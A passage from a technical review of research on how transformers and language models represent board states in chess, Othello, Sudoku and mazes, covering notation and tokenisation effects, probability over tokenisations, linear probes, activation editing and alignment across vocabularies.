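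They also trained networks to compose permutations directly, with one token for each permutation, and recorded how many layers each type of network needed to exceed 90% accuracy. A recurrent network, which updates a stored state at every token, needed only one layer at every length tested. Transformers needed more layers as the sequences grew, even for a set of 60 operations that constant-depth circuits can handle in theory. Transformers may therefore fail to learn a shallow solution even where one exists.

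Ordinary chess games do not seem to reach this limit. Toshniwal and colleagues trained an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, on the same UCI games as their transformer. After 200,000 games, the LSTM chose a legal square for the piece that moved next 93.4% of the time, compared with 97.7% for the transformer. The LSTM should have done better if the limit on depth mattered most. When they let the transformer attend only to the last 50 tokens, its score fell to 95.8%. With the smallest training set, the same restriction lowered its score from 74.0% to 69.5%. Access to the whole game apparently helped more than the ability to update a state step by step.

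A model that reads FEN doesn't have to replay the moves to find the current position. Junkin and Nathanson argue that a PGN model has to learn two functions, one from the moves to the board and one from the board to a good move, while a FEN model needs only the second. Their fine-tuned Llama, which read FEN, chose the same move as the engine Stockfish in about 58% of positions, compared with 40% for their PGN model. They estimated Llama's Elo rating at 2630 and the PGN model's at about 2000, though elsewhere they put the gap at roughly 500 points.

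These models differed in much more than notation. Llama was a larger, pretrained model with 1.3 billion parameters, and its prompts listed the legal moves. Its training data paired each position with the engine's best move, while the PGN model learned from whole games in which Black was often a much weaker engine. The small FEN network, which was the same size as the PGN model, also chose the engine's move more often than the PGN model did. But it could attend to the whole string at once, while causal masking in the PGN model let each token draw only on earlier ones. Each result also comes from a single training run.

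The gap in strength therefore cannot measure how much worse a model plays when it has to reconstruct the board. The PGN model made legal moves nearly 100% of the time with neither a board nor a list of legal moves in its input, so it had reconstructed enough of the position to follow the rules.

### Notations a model has read before

Unlike a network trained from scratch on UCI, a general language model was already trained on an unknown amount of both UCI and SAN. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, trained two such models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama3.1-8B, on chess puzzles by reinforcement learning. They rewarded each move by the probability of winning that a strong chess network assigned to it. Both models improved when the moves were in SAN and did far worse in UCI. The researchers suspect that SAN was much more common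 in the models' original training text, but they did not have that text to check.

Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) provide some support for this explanation in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*. To create training data, they asked two larger language models to explain chess moves in UCI notation, but many of the explanations used SAN instead.

The SAN and UCI prompts that Hwang and colleagues used differed in information as well as notation. Their standard prompt gave the position in FEN and listed the legal moves in SAN, including the marks for check and checkmate. One list includes "Qg7#", where "#" means checkmate. In UCI the same move is "g6g7", which doesn't show that it is checkmate. A trained Qwen2.5-3B chose "Qg7#" after describing it in its reasoning as a "capture method", although g7 was empty. A fair comparison would use SAN without the marks, but the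 researchers report no such test.

The researchers also replaced the FEN position with the PGN history, or gave both, and found little difference. This may reflect invariance to notation, or the models may have made little use of either format. Without the list of legal moves, the models learned nothing useful. In a separate test, six untrained models were given a position and one to five moves, and all scored 0% at writing the resulting FEN string.

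That zero partly reflects the notation of the answer. Kim, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation*, gave a similar task to Qwen3-8B, a later Alibaba model, and measured the share of the board's eight ranks it got right. The model scored 47.4% when the board was an ASCII diagram, with one character per square, and 3.9% in FEN. To record the opening move Nf3 in a diagram, a model swaps a knight with a full stop. In FEN, it must count empty squares to change "8" to "5N2" and "RNBQKBNR" to "RNBQKB1R". The model also broke the required answer format more often in FEN, so some of its errors may have been unrelated to chess. When it received a FEN string and had time to reason, it often drew the diagram first.

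Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned three models on 100,000 positions paired with the best move, using either FEN or diagrams, and tested each model in both formats. The table gives the percentage of test positions in which the model found the best move.

| Model | FEN-trained, FEN test | FEN-trained, diagram test | Diagram-trained, FEN test | Diagram-trained, diagram test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18.1 | 14.6 | 16.8 | 18.1 |
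| Qwen3-14B | 19.9 | 16.1 | 19.4 | 20.6 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 17.2 | 15.2 | 15.7 | 17.6 |

The models did about equally well with diagrams and FEN when tested in the format they were trained on. The large initial gap therefore did not prevent them from learning the new task, although choosing a move does not require writing out a board. Testing the models in the other format bears more directly on the invariance argument, because the same network is given the same position in two formats. Most of the skill carried over in these tests, and more of it carried over from diagrams to FEN than from FEN to diagrams.

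A model can have similar accuracy in two formats and still give different answers. If it is right 18.1% of the time in one format and 16.8% in the other, it could be right about almost entirely different positions in each. Testing invariance requires comparing the two answers for each position, including positions where both are wrong.

Kim and colleagues also added training on legal moves and on the position after each move. Training Olmo this way in FEN raised its accuracy in FEN from 17.2% to 18.5% but cut its accuracy on diagrams from 15.2% to 7.7%. The same training in diagrams raised its accuracy in both formats. Extra training on the transition rule can therefore make a model more dependent on the notation used in that training, although the two Qwen models showed no such drop.

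Before training another Qwen2.5 7B model, Dionisopoulos and colleagues compared FEN, FEN with added spaces, and a diagram. All three formats scored about the same, and the researchers picked the diagram after reading the model's answers. They chose UCI for moves because the finer points of SAN could cause avoidable errors. They trained the model first on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning, and it beat OpenAI's much larger gpt-oss-120b on several of their chess tests. If unfamiliarity with UCI was the problem for Hwang and colleagues, training can overcome it.

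### Uneven tokens

General tokenisers merge FEN characters unevenly. In one FEN string shown by Dionisopoulos and colleagues, the Qwen2.5 tokeniser splits the rank "PPP3PP" into "PPP", "3" and "PP", so three tokens cover eight squares, while the rank "p3bN1p" takes at least five. A model that counts along a rank to find a file has to learn how many squares each token covers. In "R4RK1", the tokeniser merges the castled king with the rook beside it into "RK". If the rook moved away, the king would get its own token, with a different vector, though it had not moved.

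Diagrams reduce the problem but don't remove it. In the tokenisers of several Qwen and Llama models, a full stop, which marks an empty square, forms a single token with the line break after it, while a pawn and a line break form two. An empty square at the right-hand edge is therefore tokenised differently from one elsewhere. The researchers noticed this too late to change their own training, but they recommend putting a space before each line break.

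Such irregularities can greatly affect training. Junkin and Nathanson report that neither Llama nor Pythia, another pretrained model, learned the task with its default tokeniser. Both trained steadily once the researchers split the merged letters and replaced the digits, but they made the two changes together, so it's unclear which mattered more.

Networks built for chess can avoid general tokenisers. *Mixture of Masters* uses a 32-character vocabulary, which also keeps its models small. A standard vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would have added 25 million parameters to a network of 51 million. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) splits each move into components and scores them with four separate network outputs, so different moves can share components. This model never plays an illegal move, but only because a separate chess program tracks the board and discards illegal options, so its legality is no evidence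 that the network tracks the board state.

A researcher can change the notation without these side effects by replacing each token with a unique new token and training from scratch. The information, computation and token boundaries stay the same, and the model has no prior training on either vocabulary. This makes experiments that give one Othello network two vocabularies especially useful.

### Comparing probabilities across tokenisations

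When two models cut moves into different tokens, their token probabilities are not comparable. A researcher needs the probability of the whole move. If a move m can be spelled with several token sequences v = v₁ … vₙ, its probability after the history h is

p(m | h) = Σᵥ ∏ᵢ p(vᵢ | h, v₁, …, vᵢ₋₁).

To get the probability of a string, one multiplies the token probabilities within each way of splitting it into tokens, then adds the products. In *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, Cao and Rimell (2021) argue for this sum because the usual practice of scoring only the split the tokeniser would produce mixes the quality of the model with that of the tokeniser.

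Suppose that model A can write "Nf3" in three ways, with these made-up probabilities:

| Spelling | Token probabilities | Product |
|---|---|---|
| N, f3 | 0.50 × 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Nf, 3 | 0.20 × 0.90 | 0.18 |
| N, f, 3 | 0.50 × 0.05 × 0.80 | 0.02 |
| All spellings | | 0.50 |

Model B has a single token for the whole move and gives it a probability of 0.45. If the tokeniser's own spelling is "N, f3" and the researcher counts only that spelling, model A appears to give the move a probability of 0.30, so B looks better. When the researcher adds the probabilities of all three spellings, A gives the move a higher probability than B does.

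The 0.50 still includes cases where the model goes on to write "Nf3+". *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (Pimentel and Meister, 2024) found the same mistake in many studies of how people read. The tokenisers of GPT models, among others, attach each space to the word that follows it, so a word's tokens do not show where it ends. The correction is to multiply by the probability that a new word starts after the last token, and divide by the probability that a new word starts where this one does. If the previous move is certainly complete, the divisor is 1. If model A then follows "Nf3" with a space 96% of the time, the exact string has a probability of 0.50 × 0.96 = 0.48.

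In SAN, the researcher also has to decide which spellings count as the same move. If a knight moving to f3 does not give check, "Nf3+" is a misspelling of "Nf3". A test of which move the model prefers should count both spellings, but a test of whether the model knows the position should not accept "Nf3+", because the wrong check mark is evidence that the model is mistaken about the board.

Average scores also depend on how moves are split into tokens. *Perplexity* is the exponential of the average loss, so a perplexity of 4 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. If a model gives the two-token spelling "N, f3" a total probability of 0.30, its perplexity on that spelling is 1/√0.30 ≈ 1.8 per token but 1/0.30 ≈ 3.3 per move. A finer tokenisation can therefore make a model look more certain by spreading the same uncertainty over more tokens.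 To avoid this, Cao and Rimell divide by the number of words, and Toshniwal and colleagues count each chess move once. Measured per move, the piece labels used by Toshniwal and colleagues lowered perplexity from 23.6 to 15.9 with 15,000 training games, and from 7.7 to 7.4 with 200,000.

Counting the extra tokenizations usually makes little difference to the likelihood of ordinary text. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, found that it changed the log-likelihood by no more than 0.5% in most cases, and by more in texts with long, complex words. Cao and Rimell found improvements in perplexity of up to 1.9%, the largest on scientific abstracts, which were unlike the news articles in their model's training data. Chess notation is also unlike most of a general model's training data, so researchers should measure the effect rather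 than assume it is small.

Adding up the probabilities a model gives to every possible tokenisation of a text is easy for a single move. A four-character string such as "e2e4" has only three places where a tokeniser could cut it, so there are at most eight ways to split it. An efficient method for long texts is very unlikely to exist, because *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proves that computing the exact sum is #P-hard.

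## Reading and editing the board inside a network

Because a high rate of legal moves doesn't show that a network represents the board, researchers train probes to read the board from its activations, then edit the activations to change what the probes read. They developed the method on Li and colleagues' Othello network, which later researchers call Othello-GPT.

Li and colleagues first checked that such a network does not simply memorise games. They trained a second network on 20 million games that never began with C5, one of Black's four possible opening moves. Although a quarter of the tree of possible games was missing from its training data, the network's most probable move was illegal only 0.02% of the time.

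### Training a probe

A probe needs activations paired with correct answers. The researcher feeds the network part of a game and records the residual stream at the latest move, after a chosen layer. This gives a vector x of 512 numbers. A short program replays the same moves to find the true contents of all 64 squares. For each square s, a linear probe multiplies x by a table of weights W_s to get one score each for black, white and empty, and converts the scores to probabilities:

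p_s = softmax(W_s x).

Training adjusts the probe's weights W_s to raise the probability of the right answer, while the network's weights stay fixed. The researcher then counts the probe's mistakes on positions that were not used in training.

The error rate needs a baseline. About 53% of the squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty, so a probe that ignored x and always predicted "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. A stricter baseline is a probe on a network with the same architecture but random weights. Such a network still preserves some information about the moves. A linear probe on it was wrong on about 27% of squares, so only an improvement on that figure can come from training.

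Li and colleagues also tried a more powerful probe with two layers, softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂ x)), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. They applied both probes to the main network, an untrained one, and one trained on games drawn from a collection of about 140,000 human games, mostly from championships. The table gives the percentage of squares each probe got wrong at the network layer where it did best.

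| Network | Linear probe | Two-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Human games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Random games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

The linear probe did only slightly better on the trained networks than on the untrained one, while the two-layer probe recovered nearly the whole board from the network trained on random games. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

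*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the concern that the probe, rather than the network, may have computed the board. The result from the untrained network partly addresses this. The same kind of probe got a quarter of the squares wrong there, so it could not work out the board from a scrambled record of the moves. But the trained network might have done only part of the calculation, with the probe doing the rest.

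### Changing one square

A probe can be accurate even if the network never uses the board it represents. To test whether the network does, the researcher changes the represented board and leaves the transcript alone. Suppose Black has opened at C5. Black now has discs on C5, D4, D5 and E5, White has one on E4, and White can play C4, C6 or E6. The researcher edits the activations until the probe classifies D5 as white. On the altered board, White's legal moves would be B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5. C6 is no longer legal because it relied on capturing the disc at D5. B5, D3 and F5 become legal because each would trap a black disc between the new white disc and the one at D5.

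A network that derived legal moves straight from the transcript would still favour C6. No legal game leads to this board, because Black's first move always flips a disc and here none has flipped, so the training data can't have taught the network to connect this transcript with the new moves.

Li and colleagues made the edit by gradient descent, the same procedure that trains a probe, but they held the probe fixed and adjusted the activations:

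x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x.

B′ is the altered board, L measures how far the probe's reading is from B′, and α sets the size of each step. Editing a single layer was unlikely to be enough, because later layers also use the activations from earlier moves, which still reflect the original board. The researchers therefore repeated the edit in each of the last five layers in turn.

To score an edit, they counted the legal moves on the altered board, took that many of the network's most probable moves, and compared the two sets. In the example above, the altered board has five legal moves. If the network's top five were B5, C4, C6, D3 and E6, it would have one false positive (C6) and one false negative (F5), for two errors in total.

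They ran 1,000 tests with altered boards that could arise in a legal game and 1,000 with boards that could not. Without an edit, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors on the reachable boards and 2.59 on the unreachable ones. The edit reduced these averages to 0.12 and 0.06. Since errors under this scoring always come in pairs, an average of 0.12 means that at least 94% of the edits produced exactly the right set of moves.

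This is much stronger evidence than the probe's accuracy. If gradient descent had only pushed the activations into some unusual state that happened to change the output, the network would have been very unlikely to produce the correct legal moves for hundreds of different boards.

### Mine, yours and empty

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that a linear probe could read the board after all. They used Li and colleagues' network but changed the probe's labels for each square from black, white or empty to "mine" (a disc of the player about to move), "yours" (a disc of the opponent) or empty.

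The change matters because of what a linear probe can compute. For an occupied square, let m be +1 if the disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours". Let t be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. Writing black as +1 and white as −1, the disc's colour is

c = m · t.

A linear probe can add m and t with any weights, but it can't multiply them, so it would fail to recover the colour even from activations that contained both values exactly. A two-layer probe can multiply them. The one that Li and colleagues trained was probably doing a multiplication that the network didn't need, because the rules of Othello are the same for both players and a network that predicts moves for both can process every position from the mover's side.

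On the old labels, Nanda and colleagues' linear probes were right on at most 75.0% of squares, and their two-layer probes were right on 98.7%. On the new labels, linear probes reached 99.6%. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own eight-layer network and found nearly the same contrast, with best scores of 75.8% on the old labels and 99.5% on the new ones.

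The baselines in these papers are less consistent. Nanda and colleagues report 34% to 37% accuracy for linear probes on an untrained network, whereas Li and colleagues' figures imply about 73%. Nanda and colleagues got 61.8% just by guessing the most common content of each square at each point in the game, so their untrained baseline looks too low. The result also holds against the 73% baseline.

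A linear representation also makes editing simpler. Each row of the probe's weights is a direction in the space of activations, and Nanda and colleagues added one of these directions to the residual stream at every layer:

x′ = x + α w_{s,d}.

Here w_{s,d} is the probe's vector for square s and content d, and α sets the strength of the edit. The edit adds the square's "mine" vector to flip a disc from "yours" to "mine", or its "empty" vector to erase the disc. The table gives the average number of errors over 1,000 test cases, scored as before.

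| Change to the board | No edit | Gradient edit | Added vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Adding a vector worked at least as well as gradient descent and made an accidental effect much less likely. Networks trained on several variants of Othello behave similarly, and *MetaOthello* (2026) found that vectors from one variant can edit the board in another.

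The result doesn't seem to depend on one architecture. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including versions of GPT-2, T5 and LLaMA-2. They recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy, using a method that needed no labelled boards. They also found that the models had learned similar features.

### Choosing what to look for

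If the research had stopped with Li and colleagues' linear probes, a reader could have concluded that the network did not represent the board in any simple way. Nanda and colleagues warn against projecting human preconceptions onto a network, and give an example from physics. A network that calculates gravity might contain a number equal to the square of the distance between two objects. It would represent squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law, linearly, even though it would represent distance itself nonlinearly.

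Sudoku is a more extreme case than Othello. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on written solutions to 2.7 million puzzles, with each token placing one digit in one cell. The trained network completely solved 97.5% of new puzzles. Just after the network had read a puzzle's clues, linear probes for the digit in each cell reached only 80% accuracy. Probes for whether a digit already appeared in a given row, column or 3×3 box, and for which digits could still go in each cell, reached 100% in the middle layers.

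Whether a digit may go in an empty cell depends only on whether it already appears in the cell's row, column or box, not on which cell holds it. A probe for individual cells therefore tests for details that the rules of Sudoku don't require, and a network that leaves them out isn't failing to represent the state.

Kniazev and Fijalkow then took the digit the network was about to place and edited the activations as if that digit were already in the target cell's row, column and box. The network's first choice changed in 99% of the 300 test positions. This is weak evidence on its own, because almost any large disturbance might change the first choice. Stronger evidence is that the new first choice was a valid placement on the original grid about three-quarters of the time when they edited the third or fourth layer.

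Even a successful probe may miss part of the structure. A linear probe for Othello has 64 × 3 = 192 directions, and nothing in its design relates the direction for "mine at C4" to the one for "mine at C5" or "empty at C4". Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built a probe with one vector r_s for each square and one vector f_c for each of the three possible contents. It turns the activations into a matrix B and scores each combination as

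r_sᵀ B f_c.

This probe reached 99% accuracy with 56,582 weights, compared with 98,304 for the linear probe. The square vectors also reflected the layout of the board. About 60% of the closest pairs of vectors represented neighbouring squares, a much higher share than in control probes trained on artificial data. The network must have learned this geometry from the games.

Lee and colleagues also edited several squares at once and got almost no errors. But they tried many edit strengths on each test position, which makes the result look better than a fixed strength would. They do not claim that the network itself stores squares and their contents separately.

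### Where the board affects the prediction

Hazineh and colleagues tested whether smaller Othello networks also use the board. Their smallest network had one layer and one attention head, yet about 95% of its predicted moves were legal. They report that linear probes read the board about as accurately from a one-layer network as from the first layer of the eight-layer network, where accuracy was 90.8%.

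The editing test started from a position with two possible next moves. After the network processed one move, its activations were changed to represent the board after the other. If the network used its board representation to choose moves, its output should resemble its usual output after the other move. The edit had little effect in the one-layer networks. They predicted fairly well and contained a decodable board, but they did not use it to choose moves. A network with four layers and one attention head did use its board to choose moves.

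The architecture may explain the difference. A move is legal only if several squares have the right contents together, such as "yours" at D4 and "mine" at E4. The unembedding can't check combinations like this because it only adds up weighted contributions to each move's score. In a one-layer network, only the unembedding comes after the layer, so the layer has to work out legal moves while it is still working out the board, and an edit to the finished board comes too late to affect that step. The encoded board was also only 90.8% accurate, which means about six of the 64 squares were wrong.

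In the eight-layer network, too, edits to a single layer worked best in the middle layers and had no effect in the last two, even though probes were about as accurate there as anywhere. High probe accuracy at a layer therefore does not guarantee that editing the board there will have an effect.

Edits also worked less well late in the game. In a related result, Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move, the network sometimes computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. They checked when the moves first appeared by applying the unembedding to each layer. Late in the game, the board is filling up and an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so a simpler rule may often be enough to find one.

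Even so, when Nanda and colleagues edited every layer in 1,000 late positions, average errors fell from 1.99 to 0.11. The network may use a shortcut for an early prediction and then correct it using the board. Hazineh and colleagues changed only one layer at a time, which may be why they saw weaker effects in the same part of the game.

### Deleting a chess piece

Random games are an unusually favourable training set, because they cover a wide range of positions and the best prediction depends only on which moves are legal. The network that Li and colleagues trained on human games did much worse. Its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time, and even the two-layer probe misclassified 9.4% of the squares. These results raised the possibility that networks learn to track a board only from artificial data.

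In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) suspected that the human dataset had been too small. He trained an eight-layer and a sixteen-layer network on 16 million human chess games from the website Lichess, written in PGN with one token per character. The larger network made legal moves 99.8% of the time. All 100 games sampled from it differed from every game in the training data by the tenth turn.

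Each square now had 13 possible contents: six types of piece for each side, plus empty. Following Nanda and colleagues, Karvonen trained separate probes on positions before White's moves and positions before Black's. The best linear probe was right on 99.6% of squares in the larger network and 99.1% in the smaller one, compared with about 75% in untrained networks. A network that receives a game as single characters can therefore learn to represent whole pieces and squares.

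To test whether the networks used their board representation, Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the probe's vector for that piece on its square, which removed it from the represented board. He left the PGN text unchanged. He then sampled five moves in each of 5,000 positions and counted how many were legal on the original board and how many were legal on the board without the piece.

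| Network | Legal on original board (%) | Legal with piece removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, no edit | 99.9 | 40.5 |
| 16 layers, edited | 85.4 | 92.0 |
| 8 layers, no edit | 99.8 | 41.0 |
| 8 layers, edited | 81.8 | 90.4 |

The first column shows that, for at least some moves, the edit did more than discourage the networks from moving the deleted piece. That alone would have improved the score a great deal, because the unedited networks scored badly on the altered board mainly by continuing to move that piece. In the larger network, 92.0% of the moves were legal on the altered board but only 85.4% on the original, so at least 6.6% were legal only on the altered board. In one of Karvonen's examples, deleting a pawn on c2 makes it legal for White's queen to move there from d3. To choose such a move, the network has to treat the square as empty.

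The chess test is weaker than the Othello test because it doesn't check whether the network gives a reasonable probability to every newly legal move. The edits were also imprecise. After Karvonen deleted the pawn on c2, the probes read the other pawns less clearly. When he searched for the best edit strength in each position, the success rate rose to about 98%, so some of the failures came from the editing method.

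The effect again depended on the layer. When only one layer of the smaller network was edited, its moves were legal on the altered board 7.7% of the time for the first layer, 85.5% for the best middle layer, and 42.5% for the last, which is close to the 41.0% with no edit. However, *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tested a different set of chess networks and found only a weak causal link between the board its probes read and the moves the networks predicted.

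In human games, Karvonen's probes also distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050, with 90.5% accuracy in the larger network and 69.3% in an untrained one. He then averaged the network's activations over games by strong players, subtracted the average for weak players, and added the difference to the network's activations as it played.

In games that began with 20 random moves, this raised the larger network's score against the weakest level of Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2%. In games from the normal starting position, the score rose only from 69.6% to 72.3%. Random moves resemble weak play, and the network apparently predicted more of it. A poor move from a network like this may reflect its estimate of the players' strength rather than a mistake about the board.

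### Adding a passage to a maze

In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea outside board games. They trained transformers on mazes written as text. Each input listed the open connections between neighbouring cells, separated by semicolons, followed by the start and the goal, and the network had to write out the path. They studied two six-layer networks, Terry and Stan, which solved 94.3% and 96.6% of their mazes respectively and differed mainly in how they encoded each token's position in the sequence.

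Because the input lists every connection, finding the connections in the activations is weak evidence of a world model. The edits provide stronger evidence. Earlier researchers had tried and failed to edit maze networks with directions from linear probes, so Spies and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few components, called features, out of a much larger set. Researchers can train it without knowing in advance how the first network represents a maze, but Spies and colleagues still used labelled mazes to match features to connections.

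Terry had one feature for each connection, while Stan had two, one specific to that connection and one shared by all connections. Spies and colleagues suggest that the earlier edits failed because moving along a single probe direction would also have disturbed the shared feature.

To add a passage, Spies and colleagues switched on its feature at every semicolon, and to remove one they set its feature to zero. They then checked whether the network wrote the correct path for the altered maze. Adding passages worked more often than removing them, and they suggest that the networks may rely more on signs that a connection exists than on signs that it is missing.

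In Stan, every attempt to remove a passage failed because the test inputs listed one more connection than any input in its training data, and Stan could not solve mazes with inputs that long. When the researchers instead added the extra connection inside the network and left the input at its usual length, Stan followed the altered maze in 35% of cases. Its trouble with longer inputs therefore came at least partly from reading the text, not from finding a path through the maze. A network can fail on an unfamiliar written form even when its later layers could handle the state the text describes.

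### Many small rules

The 2024 analysis that Mitchell discusses describes Othello-GPT as a "bag of heuristics", which challenges the idea that the network has learned anything like the rules of the game. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from that analysis. One MLP neuron in an early layer responds when a player has just played A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It then shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".

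The rule works if Black plays A4 and traps white discs on B4 and C4 against a black disc on D4. All of these discs are now black, so they are "yours" from the viewpoint of White, who moves next. But Black may have played A4 to capture discs along another line, with D4 empty. Then the discs on B4 and C4 stay white, and the rule wrongly pushes B4, C4 and D4 toward "yours". Other rules have to correct the mistake. The rule also covers only one line of squares, so the network needs separate rules for the others.

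Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move, to predict how strongly the neuron would respond. In the layer they number 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in 913 of 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced neurons like these with the trees' output, but its accuracy dropped sharply when they removed the neurons instead.

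Singh and colleagues also removed only the neurons that respond to one pattern of discs that makes a move legal. Outside the central 4×4 area, the move's probability fell to less than 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases when that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.76% when a different pattern did. The rules clearly have an effect, but in most cases the network still gave the move a fair amount of probability, so other mechanisms must contribute. They cite work on circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next and do not take the form of local rules.

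Whether heuristics are an alternative to a world model depends on what they compute. If they derived legal moves directly from the transcript, as the castling rule does from earlier move strings, editing the represented board would have no effect. The editing experiments largely rule this out for the eight-layer Othello network, except perhaps for the early guesses it makes late in the game.

Some of the rules that researchers have found compute the contents of squares from the moves, and others, including most of those that Singh and colleagues describe, compute legal moves from the contents of squares. A network can build a causal world model from many heuristics that together compute the board and then use it to find legal moves.

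Some of this piecemeal structure is unavoidable. A move in Othello is legal if it fits one of a list of local patterns, each with a row of enemy discs between an empty square and a friendly disc. Nanda and colleagues point out that the network can't replay the game one move at a time, because that would take one layer per move, and a game can have up to 60 moves. With eight layers, the network has to process many moves in parallel. Even an exact method might look like many local checks to someone examining one neuron at a time.

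The objection is stronger against claims about how general the model is, since separate rules for each line can fail on rare patterns. Li and colleagues' tests on unreachable boards don't settle this, because the researchers wrote the altered disc directly into the activations. This tested the rules that derive legal moves from the board, but bypassed the rules that compute the board from the transcript.

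There is also less evidence for the transition rule than for the state. Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes can identify which discs the latest move flipped. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for one of those discs made the network mostly predict moves as if that disc had not flipped, and average errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49. The network therefore represents the change a move produces as well as the resulting board.

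The Othello experiments edit the network's internal board at the latest move and test only the next prediction. They do not show whether an altered disc would stay altered, or flip correctly, if the game went on. A transformer recomputes the board from the whole transcript at each new move, so the altered disc might revert to its original colour.

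## One network, two vocabularies for the same game

In the main Othello editing experiments, each network learned the game in a single vocabulary. A researcher might test whether the represented board depends on those tokens by replacing each token with a new one and training a second network on the rewritten games. The result is known in advance if the second network starts from random weights.

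### Why relabelling alone tests nothing

Every token's vector starts out random, so renaming the moves only gives C4 different random rows in the embedding table and the table that scores outputs, drawn in the same way as before. Training can produce exactly the same networks, with the rows in a different order. Even a lookup table would survive this change, so surviving it is no evidence of an abstract model of the game.

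*MetaOthello* includes such a pair of networks, one trained on ordinary Othello ("Classic") and one on the same game with scrambled tokens ("Iago"). It scores predictions with

α = 1 − D(P‖Q) / D(P‖U),

where P is the true distribution of next moves, Q is the network's prediction, U gives every move the same probability, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. A perfect prediction scores 1, blind guessing scores 0, and confident errors score below 0. The Classic network scored 0.995 and the Iago network 0.994.

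Relabelling is a real test when one network has to learn both vocabularies, because training might then produce one board representation or two. It is also a real test when the new vocabulary divides moves differently, for example into a column token and a row token, because the input then contains relationships that whole-move tokens leave out.

A network could use the same computation for both vocabularies by giving matching tokens identical input and output vectors, which would make the activations in every layer identical too. *PreAlign* (2024) uses this fact with an artificial clone of English that has the same grammar but none of the same words. But the training loss doesn't require identical vectors, since a network with separate computations for each vocabulary could predict equally well.

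### Anchor tokens

In *mOthello*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024) trained networks with the same design as Li and colleagues' on 20 million random Othello games. They translated each game into one of several artificial languages, chosen at random. In an "atomic" language, each move is one token. In a "split" language, a move takes one to three tokens, and in a "compositional" language it takes two, one for the column and one for the row.

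They then trained a two-layer probe to read the board from the sixth layer while the network processed games in one language, and applied it unchanged to games in another. In one network with two atomic languages, the probe was right on 96.5% of squares in the language it was trained on. The table gives the average accuracy in the other language for three pairs of languages. The columns show how many *anchor tokens*, or tokens that both languages used for the same thing, each pair had.

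| Languages | No anchors | 1 anchor | 2 anchors | 4 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic and atomic | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Atomic and split | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| Atomic and compositional | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.97 |

Without anchors, the probe did little or no better than always predicting "empty", which would be right for about 47% of squares over a whole game. With four anchors, it decoded the board almost perfectly, even when the second language split each move into a column and a row.

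Editing experiments supported the same conclusion. In a network whose languages had not aligned, edits guided by a probe from the wrong language left an average of 2.75 errors in the predicted moves, about the same as making no edit (2.68), while edits guided by the right probe left 0.28. In an aligned network, edits guided by the two probes left 0.20 and 0.19 errors, so that network used the shared board in both languages.

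Two languages with no token in common also aligned with each other, at 0.90, when each shared two anchors with a third language. In networks with 20 or 100 atomic languages and no anchors, some languages still aligned and formed clusters, but the researchers could not control which ones.

Some probes moved to a split or compositional language returned a nearly perfect board with black and white swapped. Hua and colleagues reasoned that a swapped board contains the same information, so they scored each probe both ways and kept the better result. This allows for one simple transformation between the two representations, but a fixed probe would miss any other.

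### Rotating one set of directions onto another

A network's choice of coordinates for the board is largely an accident of its random starting weights. Suppose a network had only two activations, and that when it reads Classic games, a probe finds these directions:

- "mine at C4": (1, 0)
- "mine at C5": (0.6, 0.8)

When the network reads Iago games, the probe finds (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6) instead. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Each Classic direction has a similarity of 0 with its Iago partner, so a probe trained on one game would fail on the other. But a quarter turn anticlockwise, which sends (x, y) to (−y, x), maps both Classic directions exactly onto their partners and raises the similarity to 1.

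*Procrustes alignment* finds the best such turn for any number of vectors. With the Classic vectors as the rows of a matrix Y and their partners as the rows of X, it looks for the matrix R that minimises

‖X − YR‖²

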